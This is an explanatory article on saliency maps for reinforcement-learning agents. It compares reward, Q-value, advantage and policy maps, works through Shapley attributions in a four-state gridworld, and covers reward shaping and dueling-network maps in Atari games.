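# Saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents: reward saliency, Q-value saliency and their known pitfalls

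## What a saliency map of a reinforcement-learning agent measures

A saliency map shows how much each part of a neural network's input affects a number the network computes. The best-known early maps explained image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for one class.

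Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards to train a program, the agent, to make sequences of decisions. Researchers have also applied saliency maps to these agents, mostly to find out which parts of a video-game screen affect how an agent plays. A classifier outputs only one kind of number, a score for each class, but the networks in a reinforcement-learning system compute several kinds: predicted rewards, estimates of future reward, and preferences among actions. Each map explains only one of these numbers, called its explained quantity, so two maps of the same agent on the same screen can differ simply because they explain different quantities.

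### States, rewards and values

In the Atari 2600 game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball destroys adds to the score. When an agent plays the game, the game is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, picks an action (such as left, right or stay), and gets back a new state and a reward, which is a single number. One such step is called a transition.

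*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used the change in the game score as the reward. The state was a stack of the last four screen frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Training replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so a brick worth many points counted the same as a brick worth one. The reward an agent trains on can therefore differ from the score on the screen, which is easy to forget when looking at a saliency map.

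The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a brick that falls 20 steps from now contributes about 0.82 to the return, and one that falls 200 steps from now contributes about 0.13.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The aim of training, in the formulation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Three further quantities describe how well a policy can expect to do:

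- The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy.
- The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle. The Q-values are 6 for left, 5 for stay and 3 for right, and the policy picks these actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then V is 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 5, and the advantages are +1, 0 and −2.

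For the best possible policy, Q(s,a) equals the expected value of r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A Q-value therefore includes the reward of the current step plus a discounted estimate of all later rewards. When the ball has just left the paddle and is nowhere near a brick, the reward for the next step is zero wherever the paddle is. The Q-values still depend on the paddle's position, because the ball will come down again. A correct map of the reward would therefore leave the paddle dark, while a correct map of a Q-value could mark it strongly.

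### What the networks output

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues called their network a deep Q-network, or DQN. It takes only the state as input and has one output per action, so a single pass gives the Q-values of all actions. Their games had between 4 and 18 actions. The design is still standard. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Q-network for a game with six actions returns six Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the largest, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. A DQN has no separate output for its policy, so anyone making a saliency map of it has to choose which Q-value to explain. With six actions, there are six possible maps of the same screen, not counting maps that compare actions.

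An actor-critic network has two kinds of output. In A3C, the version from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016), the actor gives the policy as a set of action probabilities and the critic gives an estimate of V. These outputs share all the layers below them. The actor first computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

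An Atari game supplies the reward, so neither network needs to compute it. For many tasks no one can write the reward down, so engineers use data such as people's judgements of behaviour to train a separate network, called a learned reward function, to predict it. This network outputs one number for each transition, which includes no forecast of what the agent will do later.

| Explained quantity | Where the number comes from | What a bright region marks |
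|---|---|---|
| Reward | The environment's reward function, or a learned one | What affects the payoff of this transition alone |
| V(s) | The critic | What affects the return the agent can expect from here |
| Q(s,a) | One output of a DQN | What affects the expected return of one particular action |
| A(s,a) | Q minus V | What makes one action better or worse than the policy's average |
| Action probability or logit | The actor | What affects the agent's inclination to take one action |

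### Gradient maps and perturbation maps

There are two main ways to turn an explained quantity into a saliency map. Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the quantity with respect to each input, which is how fast the quantity would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is an obvious measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest derivative magnitude over the three colour channels as the pixel's saliency.

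The same computation works for an agent. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a map that explains a Q-value, keeping only the pixels with the largest gradients and masking the rest. The method uses this map during training to steer the network towards regions relevant to the task's dynamics.

Perturbation saliency blurs, masks or removes a patch of the input, runs the network again and records how much the explained quantity changes. It does not use the derivative. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early form in which the experimenter slides a grey patch over a photograph and tracks the probability of the correct class. Each patch requires another run of the network. Testing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame separately would take 7,056 runs, so in practice people perturb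 groups of pixels or whole objects.

A function of two inputs shows that derivatives and perturbations measure different things. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂, and let "removing" an input mean setting it to 0. The derivatives are 3 and 1 everywhere. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, removing x₁ lowers f by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2, so both methods rank x₁ first. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2, the derivative still ranks x₁ first, but perturbation ranks x₂ first because removing x₁ now changes nothing. Both rankings are correct, since the derivative measures sensitivity to a small change and the perturbation measures the effect of replacing the present value with a chosen substitute. Similarly, painting a black background pixel in Breakout black has no effect, but the derivative at that pixel may be large because a bright spot there could look like a ball.

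The choice of substitute is thus part of the measurement. Black, grey and blur can give three different maps.

If the sum is capped at 1, the function becomes f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the inputs add up to 1.7 and the output is 1. The unit is saturated, so a small change in either input leaves the output at 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero and a gradient map is blank, even though removing x₁ would lower the output to 0.2. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) treats this combination of a crucial input and a near-zero gradient as a central obstacle to understanding nonlinear networks.

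Perturbation handles that case but can fail on another, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). When both inputs of the capped sum are 1, the derivatives are again zero. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Only removing both lowers the output to 0. A map made by perturbing one input at a time would therefore score both as irrelevant. Game screens can easily be redundant in this way. For instance, the ball appears in all four stacked frames, so erasing it from one may have little effect on the network's output.

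Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT as a remedy. It compares the value of every unit in the network with its value on a reference input, then divides the whole difference in output among the inputs. With a reference of (0, 0), each input in the example gets a score of 0.5. The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference. For handwritten digits they used a blank image, which is a natural choice, but I doubt there is an equally natural one for a game whose playing field is never empty.

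Researchers also use layer-wise relevance propagation and built-in attention. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's score backwards from layer to layer, splitting it among the units below so that the total stays the same. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) prefer this technique for its sharper pictures. Built-in attention adds a module to the agent's network that weights parts of the image, and those weights serve as the map.

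### One agent, several maps

The definition of the advantage shows how much the explained quantity matters. Since A = Q − V, the derivative of the advantage with respect to any pixel is the derivative of Q minus the derivative of V. Suppose that a row of remaining bricks adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action, because there are more points left to win whatever the agent does next. The row adds that amount to V too, and it cancels out of the advantage. A map of Q or V would mark the bricks, and a map of the advantage would leave them dark. Someone who reads the Q-value map as a picture of why the agent moved left would be wrong about the bricks, even if the map were a perfect account of the Q-value. (The subtraction works only for signed derivatives. Maps that show magnitudes have already thrown the sign away.)

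Policy maps have a similar problem. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so a region can affect a logit without affecting the agent's choice. Conversely, a pixel can make "left" more likely without changing its logit, by lowering the logit for "right".

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) describes a case in which saliency maps exposed a fault in an agent. The agent was a variant of the DQN that computes its Q-values from two branches, one for the state value and one for the advantages. During development it scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network, so the fault wasn't visible in its score. The researchers then mapped each branch separately with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass.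 The gradients in the value branch were strong but chaotic, and only the advantage branch had learned anything. The cause was two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the branches. This is good evidence that saliency maps can help with debugging, because the errors could be confirmed in the code, but finding them depended on mapping the branches separately.

### How common the maps are, and what they rest on

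Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the 54 works that explain an action by the features of the state, 32 use saliency maps. Of these 32, 15 use attention, 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients. Most of the experiments ran on Atari 2600 games, so the evidence comes largely from small, two-dimensional images with a few distinct objects and a visible score.

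The survey places all 32 works under explanations of a single action, but they explain different quantities. Among the perturbation methods, four works explain the policy and the value function, four explain Q-values and one explains the advantage. A map of the value function doesn't concern any particular action, so it fits poorly under that heading. Only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as squarely within the field compare their explanations with another method's, and 55 ran a user study.

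Common practice weakens the evidence further. According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers typically make maps for a few frames from one trained agent, look at them, and infer a strategy, which makes it easy to invent explanations after the fact. These explanations are hard to check because no one knows independently what a deep network depends on. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that a map can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, and it exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on 64 games. Because the program's mechanism is fully known, a gradient map from joystick to pixel can be checked against it. The mechanism of a trained agent's network is not known, so researchers can only check its maps indirectly, by altering the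 network, the input or the game and seeing whether the result fits the map.

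## A four-state gridworld: attributing the reward, the Q-value, the action and the performance

In a small enough problem, a reader can work out every reward and Q-value by hand and so check what a saliency map should show. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use such a problem, Gridworld-A, which has four ordinary squares and two goal squares. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and can move north, east, south or west. Each move gives a reward of −1, and entering a goal square adds 10 and ends the episode. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

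| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | Goal | Goal |
| y = 2 | State 3: reward 9, Q-value 9 | State 4: reward 9, Q-value 9 |
| y = 1 | State 1: reward −1, Q-value 8 | State 2: reward −1, Q-value 8 |

The numbers in the table are for moving north, the best action in all four states. Moving north from state 3 earns −1 + 10 = 9 and ends the episode. Moving north from state 1 earns −1 now and 9 on the next move, so the Q-value is 8.

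The agent observes only its coordinates, x and y. These are the two features of the state, so a saliency map of this agent has two entries, one for each feature.

### Shapley values

Beechey and colleagues score the features with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players and the explained quantity is the payoff. Let v(C) be the best estimate of that quantity for someone who knows only the features in the set C. The Shapley value of feature i is

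φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i added) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. In words, it is the average change in the estimate when someone learns feature i, over all the orders in which they could learn the features. With two features, there are only two cases to average: learning y first, and learning y after x.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

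- The scores add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two quantities are the weighted sums of their scores.

The rule can credit redundant features because it considers every set of features. For the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 1, removing one input at a time gave each a score of zero. Shapley values give each input 0.5 if a missing input counts as 0.

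We still need to define what an agent or observer would estimate without some of the features. Beechey and colleagues average over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates a side effect of this choice with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. If the two inputs are correlated, x₂ gets a non-zero score even though the function never uses it, because x₂ carries information about x₁. The alternative, filling in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, gives x₂ a score of zero but can produce combinations of features that never occur in the game. In Gridworld-A the agent visits all four states equally often, so x and y are independent and both methods give the same answer.

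### Four scores for the same coordinate

We start with y's contribution to the Q-value of moving north in state 1. Someone who knows neither coordinate would estimate this Q-value as the average over the four states, (8 + 8 + 9 + 9)/4 = 8.5. Learning that y = 1 leaves only states 1 and 2 and lowers the estimate to 8. Someone who already knows that x = 1 would average over states 1 and 3, which also gives 8.5, and learning y would lower that estimate to 8 too. The change is −0.5 in both cases, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5.

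For performance, Beechey and colleagues measure how much return the agent would actually collect from state 1 if it could not see some of the features there. An agent that cannot see y acts on the average of its policy over the states it might be in. The policy is to go north in all of them, so the agent still goes north and collects 8, and y contributes 0 to performance.

The paper gives these two scores, and the same arithmetic gives scores for the reward and the action. The reward for moving north is −1 in states 1 and 2 and 9 in states 3 and 4, which averages 4. Learning y lowers the estimate from 4 to −1 whether or not x is known, so y scores −5. The probability of moving north is 1 in every state, so no feature can change it and y scores 0.

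| Explained quantity in state 1 | Without y | With y | Score of y | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward of North | 4 | −1 | −5 | Added here |
| Q-value of North | 8.5 | 8 | −0.5 | Beechey and colleagues |
| Probability of North | 1 | 1 | 0 | Added here |
| Performance (return actually collected) | 8 | 8 | 0 | Beechey and colleagues |

All four scores are correct. The y-coordinate shows how far away the goal is, which helps predict rewards and returns but is irrelevant to the choice of action, since the agent should go north anyway. Someone who saw y marked on a Q-value map and concluded that the agent was using y to steer would be wrong. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a performance score of zero that y is unimportant in the gridworld. *BXRL* (2026) points out that this score can be zero even for a feature that is deeply embedded in the environment's dynamics,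 if the feature does not affect which decision is best.

Performance scores are not always zero. The 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues includes a similar grid in which the agent should go east in state 1 and north everywhere else. From state 1, the agent collects 6 if it sees both coordinates or only x, 4 if it sees only y, and 0 on average if it sees neither, because it then goes north six times out of seven and keeps bumping into a wall. This gives scores of 4 for x and 2 for y. In state 2, the score of y is negative because state 2 is in the same row as state 1, so an agent that sees only y is more likely to go east by mistake than one that sees neither coordinate.

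A feature's scores for action probability and performance can also differ. Suppose a driver reaches a junction where left and right are equally short routes to the destination, and turns left only because of a road sign. Beechey and colleagues note that the sign gets a large score for the action and zero for performance, because turning right would have been just as good.

### A forced move with a blank value map

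The gridworld is unusual because the same action is best in every state. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the best move changes from position to position, and a map of the state value can still fail to show which squares matter. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent. The reward is −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the agent always draws. In their example, the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent has to block, so we would expect the map to highlight those two squares.

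All nine squares score zero on a map of the optimal state value, because every position the agent reaches has a value of 0 and so no square helps to predict the value. The two noughts score highest on the map of performance, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and would then lose.

The value function doesn't reflect the threat because it is calculated for an agent that sees the noughts and deals with them. But the Q-value of a move that fails to block is −1 here. By the first of Shapley's conditions, the scores for that Q-value must add up to −1 minus the move's average Q-value, so they can't all be zero if the move is safe in other positions. A map of a rejected move's Q-value can therefore show a threat that a map of V doesn't. Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, to agents' value functions. Beechey and colleagues argue that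 the results explain the value function as a predictor and have no meaningful relation to how the agent behaves or performs.

### How the Q-value map contains the reward map

In the gridworld, y scores −5 for the reward but only −0.5 for the Q-value, because the Q-value also includes the value of the next state. Moving north from state 1 or 2, in the bottom row (y = 1), leads to a state worth 9. Moving north from state 3 or 4 leads to a goal, which has a value of 0 because no further reward is available. The average is 4.5, so knowing that y = 1 raises the estimate of the next state's value by 4.5. Adding this to the reward score gives the Q-value score, −5 + 4.5 = −0.5.

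The same relation holds for gradients. It starts from the Bellman equation, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write for a reward that depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′)] + γ E[V(s′)]

The expectations run over the next states that can follow action a in state s. If the state can vary smoothly, as the brightness of a pixel can, both sides have derivatives with respect to s:

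∇Q(s,a) = ∇E[R(s,a,s′)] + γ ∇E[V(s′)]

So a gradient map of the Q-value is the map of the expected reward plus a discounted map of the expected value of the next state. If the next state follows from the present one by a known rule, s′ = f(s,a), the last term becomes γ (∂f/∂s)ᵀ ∇V(s′), which is the gradient of V at the next state carried back through the rules of the game. (A map of a reward network usually treats s and s′ as separate inputs. To fit into this sum, its s′ half has to be carried back through the same rules.)

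Several differences between reward saliency and Q-value saliency follow.

| | Reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | s, a and s′ | s and a |
| Depends on the policy | No | Yes |
| Looks ahead | One step | To the end of the episode |

The gridworld shows how Q-value saliency depends on the policy. An agent that picks its directions at random needs 8 further moves on average from the upper row, so the Q-value of North in state 1 drops from 8 to 1. In state 3 the Q-value stays at 9, because North ends the episode at once. The gap between the rows grows from 1 to 8, and a Q-value map would mark y far more strongly, although the game and the action are the same. The gap in reward is 10 under either policy. The Shapley score of the reward changes from −5 to about −3.3, but only because the random agent spends two thirds of its time in the lower row, which shifts the average.

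Having s′ among the inputs also matters. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability, and the reward is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. A map of the reward would mark whatever distinguishes the two next states. If the reward were 1 in both cases, there would be nothing to mark. The Q-value is the same either way, because it depends on the reward only through its expected value. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the only information about the reward that a Q-function loses, since two reward functions have the same Q-function if and only if they have the same expected reward for every state and action.

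### Trained networks need not obey the relation

The gradient relation holds for the true Q-function, but a network trained to fit Q-values can fit them closely and still have inaccurate gradients. For example, if a network outputs the true Q-value plus 0.01 sin(1000x), its output is off by at most 0.01, but its derivative with respect to x can be off by 10.

*First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier, 2025) measured such errors on a problem with a known solution. The state and the action are numbers between −1 and 1, the next state is the action, and the reward is 0.2a − (a − s)². Since the next state doesn't depend on s, the second term of the relation vanishes, and Q and the reward have the same derivative with respect to s. A network trained only on values had a mean squared error of 0.045 in the Q-value and 0.43 in its derivative with respect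 to the action. Training a network to match the derivatives of the Bellman equation as well reduced these errors to 0.013 and 0.021. The comparison leaves out the derivative with respect to the state, which saliency maps use, but training on values alone doesn't constrain that derivative either.

The same problem arises in finance. According to *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026), there is no reason to expect a critic trained on values to approximate the gradient of the value function well. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses the term "Sobolev inductive bias" for the assumption that a network's gradient can be used in place of the gradient of the function it approximates.

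A gradient map can therefore describe a Q-network perfectly but still describe the game poorly. Likewise, if someone trains a reward network and a Q-network separately and their maps don't satisfy the relation, this is not evidence that either map is wrong about its own network.

### Potential shaping changes the maps and not the behaviour

Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. One form of it leaves the best policy unchanged. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, that is zero in terminal states, and replace the reward with

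R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the pairs cancel. Nothing is left over at the far end, either because the episode finishes in a state with zero potential or because discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. The return from s₀ thus shifts by the same amount whatever the agent does, which gives

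Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

A′(s,a) = A(s,a)

The ranking of actions in each state stays the same, and so does the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Skalse and colleagues state the result for any policy with γ below 1. It also holds in Gridworld-A, where γ = 1, as long as the agent eventually reaches a goal.

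Shaping therefore subtracts ∇Φ(s) from the gradient map of the Q-value and leaves the gradient map of the advantage unchanged. It changes both halves of the reward's gradient map, subtracting ∇Φ(s) from the half for the present state and adding γ∇Φ(s′) to the half for the next state.

In the extreme case, the potential is the optimal state value V. In Gridworld-A, V is 8 in the lower row, 9 in the upper row and 0 at the goals. The shaped reward for moving north is −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 from state 1 and 9 + 0 − 9 = 0 from state 3. The shaped Q-value of North is 8 − 8 = 0 in the lower row and 9 − 9 = 0 in the upper row. Because both quantities are zero in every state, the scores of y go from −5 and −0.5 to zero. The optimal policy is unchanged. Only mistakes still have a non-zero reward, −1 for a wasted move and −2 for going back south from the upper row. In general, with this potential, the expected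 reward and the Q-value of an optimal agent both equal the advantage.

Shaping can also make an irrelevant feature look important. Let Φ be 10 in states 1 and 3 and zero elsewhere. The Q-value of North drops to −2 in state 1 and −1 in state 3, and stays at 8 and 9 in the right-hand column. In state 1, y's score is still −0.5, but x's is now −5. A map of the Q-value would show the agent's column (x) as ten times as important as its row (y), even though the column makes no difference in this game. The shaping would not change a map of the advantage.

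Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, show that shaping can obscure a plot of a reward function. They plotted the reward for every possible move on a 10 by 10 grid, with a reward of 1 at a goal in one corner and 0 everywhere else. The plot was easy to read until they added a potential based on the distance to the goal. They then searched over potentials for the simplest equivalent reward function, for example the one with the smallest average magnitude, and plotted that instead. On the shaped grid, this produced a plot close to the original. It worked less well on learned reward functions, which remained noisy. For gradient saliency maps, they suggest looking for a potential that makes the gradients sparse, but they did not test this.

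This remedy has two possible drawbacks. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, as Jenner and Gleave acknowledge, so two rewards with the same optimal policy may still produce different agents in practice. The simplified reward may also be less informative. With V as the potential, every correct move in Gridworld-A gets a reward of zero, and those zeros no longer show where the goal is.

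### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues (2025) divide what can be explained about an agent into behaviour (which action it takes), outcomes (what follows from its actions) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). In Gridworld-A, the probability of North is behaviour, performance is an outcome, and the Q-value is a prediction. The paper lists immediate reward as a possible outcome but works out only the expected return. The score of −5 for the reward comes from treating the reward as something to predict. If the reward were treated as an outcome, the score would be 0, because an agent that cannot see y in state 1 still goes north and still gets −1.

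The same feature can have a positive score under one of these headings and a negative score under another. In a small version of Mastermind, the agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue gets a large positive score for behaviour and for the outcome, because the agent uses it to choose the next guess. It gets a large negative score for the prediction, because any other clue would have identified the code and left the agent with better prospects.

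Prediction scores also can't be averaged into a general measure of importance. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's score averages exactly zero over the states the agent visits. In Gridworld-A, for example, y scores −0.5 in the lower row and +0.5 in the upper row. Behaviour scores also average zero, but outcome scores do not.

They also warn against reading causes into the scores, and their own work contains an example. In 2023 they reported a low score for the x-coordinate of a taxi that had to pick up a passenger and a high score for its y-coordinate, and explained at some length why this made sense. The 2025 paper reports that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. It calls the earlier explanation "not entirely incorrect", since it had covered some of the feature combinations and overlooked the others. Even in a simple game, people who knew the method well had evidently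 found a plausible explanation for the wrong scores.

The exact calculation is feasible only for small problems, because the computation required grows in proportion to the number of states times 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. A version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states was close to the limit. The input to an Atari agent, four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, has 28,224 features if each pixel counts as one.

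*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the scores instead. One network predicts the agent's behaviour or expected return when some features are missing, and a second learns the Shapley values from those predictions. On a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where exact answers are available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, although errors in the first network carried over to the second. Replacing the first network with single random samples avoided those carried-over errors and halved the training time.

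Beechey and Şimşek then tested versions of Mastermind with up to 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. Training converged after roughly the same number of updates at every size, about a million for the first network and somewhat fewer for the second. This is encouraging about the computation required but is little evidence of accuracy, because no one can compute the exact scores for games of this size. The second network's training loss measures only how well it explains the first network's approximations. They checked one position by eye and found that the clues from recent guesses had the most influence and the unused rows had almost none, as one would expect. They have not tested the explanations on users, and continuous states remain difficult because an agent's stored experience covers them only sparsely.

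## A driving game: gradient maps of state value and advantage

In the Atari game Enduro, the player overtakes other cars on a road and tries not to hit them. New cars appear as small shapes on the horizon and grow as the player catches up. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this game for some of the earliest saliency maps of a deep reinforcement-learning agent. They applied the gradient method that Simonyan and colleagues had developed for photographs to a new kind of Q-network, which computes state value and advantage separately. The network computes both from the same screen, so any difference between their saliency maps comes from the quantity being explained.

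### How the network splits the Q-value

An ordinary DQN passes the screen through convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then through fully connected layers, which output one Q-value per action. The dueling network keeps the convolutional layers but splits into two streams after them. The value stream outputs a single number, V(s), and the advantage stream outputs one number per action, A(s,a). A last step combines them into Q-values, so the network trains as a DQN does, without separate targets for the two streams.

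Wang and colleagues designed the dueling network to learn better, and the maps were a by-product. In many states the choice of action hardly matters. A separate value stream can learn how good such a state is from every update, whichever action the agent took. The dueling network outscored a single-stream network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games. In Enduro it scored 2,258 points, compared with 861 for a human player.

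The obvious way to combine the streams is Q = V + A, but training only ever checks the sum. Let c(s) be any function of the screen, such as the brightness of a tree beside the road. Adding c(s) to V and subtracting it from every A leaves all the Q-values unchanged, so training has no reason to prefer one split to another. Maps of both streams could then mark the tree even if the Q-values did not depend on it at all. Wang and colleagues make this argument with a constant in place of c(s), and report that the plain sum also performed poorly. They therefore subtract the average advantage:

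Q(s,a) = V(s) + [A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ A(s,a′)]

Here n is the number of actions and the sum runs over all of them. Averaging both sides over the actions makes the bracket vanish, so V(s) has to equal the average of the Q-values. Some invented numbers for Enduro show how this works:

| Scene | Q-values (left, straight on, right) | V | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
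| Car on the horizon | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 9.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Car immediately ahead | 8, 5, 8 | 7 | +1, −2, +1 |

This V is not quite the state value, because an agent that always takes the best action can expect 8 in the last scene, not 7. Subtracting the largest advantage instead of the average would fix this, because V would then equal the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues tried both and chose the average because it made training more stable. The average is also better for saliency maps, because subtracting the largest advantage makes the bracket for the best action zero in every state. Its gradient would then be zero too, and its map would always be blank.

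### Two maps of the same road

The two maps show the gradient magnitudes |∇V(s)| and |∇A(s,a*)|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage. Wang and colleagues present them for two moments in the game. With no cars in front, the value map highlighted the road, particularly the horizon, and the score, while the advantage map highlighted very little. With a car immediately in front, the advantage map became active as well.

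The table shows why the value and advantage maps differ. A car on the horizon lowers the agent's expected return by the same amount whichever way the agent steers now, so it affects V but not the bracketed advantage term. Once the car is close, it affects the advantage too, because the agent will crash unless it steers around the car. So a blank advantage map on an open road is not evidence that the network has failed to detect the horizon.

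Adding the same c(s) to every output of the advantage stream doesn't change the Q-values, because subtracting the average removes it. Wang and colleagues describe their advantage map as the derivative of the advantage stream, which suggests that they used the stream's raw output. Such a map can mark pixels that affect the output only through c(s) and so have no influence on the agent's choice. Differentiating the output after subtracting the average avoids this.

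Two moments from one game are weak evidence, but Rosynski and colleagues found a similar contrast when they mapped both streams of a dueling network playing Breakout. The value map was stronger where the ball was about to break through the bricks, which leads to many points, and the advantage map was slightly stronger at the paddle.

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, compared value and policy maps of actor-critic agents in Starpilot, a shooting game. Their policy map uses the gradient of the log-probability of an action. If z(a) is the logit of action a and π(b) the probability of action b, this gradient is

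∇log π(a) = ∇z(a) − Σ π(b) ∇z(b)

The subtraction has the same effect as in the dueling network, since anything that raises all the logits equally cancels. They scaled each map to its own range, counted a pixel as marked if it exceeded a tenth of that range, and averaged over five episodes. The value maps covered large parts of the scene at every screen resolution. In one of the two network designs, the policy maps shrank from about 28% of the pixels at 64 by 64 to 18% at 112 by 112, and concentrated on the player's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. In the other design, they stayed diffuse. How narrow a policy map is therefore depends on the network as well as on the quantity being explained.

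### What the map of an ordinary DQN mixes together

A DQN has no separate streams, but each of its Q-values still combines a state value and an advantage. Anything that affects all actions alike will appear in every action's map, as the remaining bricks did in the Breakout example. In a trained agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15, while the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, less than 0.3% of the state value. A Q-value map therefore probably shows mostly what affects the agent's prospects and little about why it chose one action over another, although this isn't certain because small differences in value can still have large gradients.

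Anyone with access to the network can separate state value from advantage. Averaging the signed gradients of all the Q-values gives the map of their average, which is the dueling network's V. Subtracting the gradient for "right" from the gradient for "left" shows what favours left over right. Neither step needs a dueling network. The Enduro pictures don't show how large the difference is in general, and researchers later measured it on other games.

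Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made gradient maps of plain DQNs playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. The maps were part of a larger toolkit centred on a plot of 120,000 game states, arranged so that states with similar activity in the network's last hidden layer lay close together. Clicking on a state showed its screen and saliency map.

In Seaquest, the player shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and must surface before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers earns a bonus. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Zahavy and colleagues show three maps of screens with a diver. One marks the diver while the agent shoots at it, another marks both the diver and an enemy, and the third leaves the diver unmarked. They conclude that the agent had not learned that divers should be collected and sometimes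 treated a diver as an enemy.

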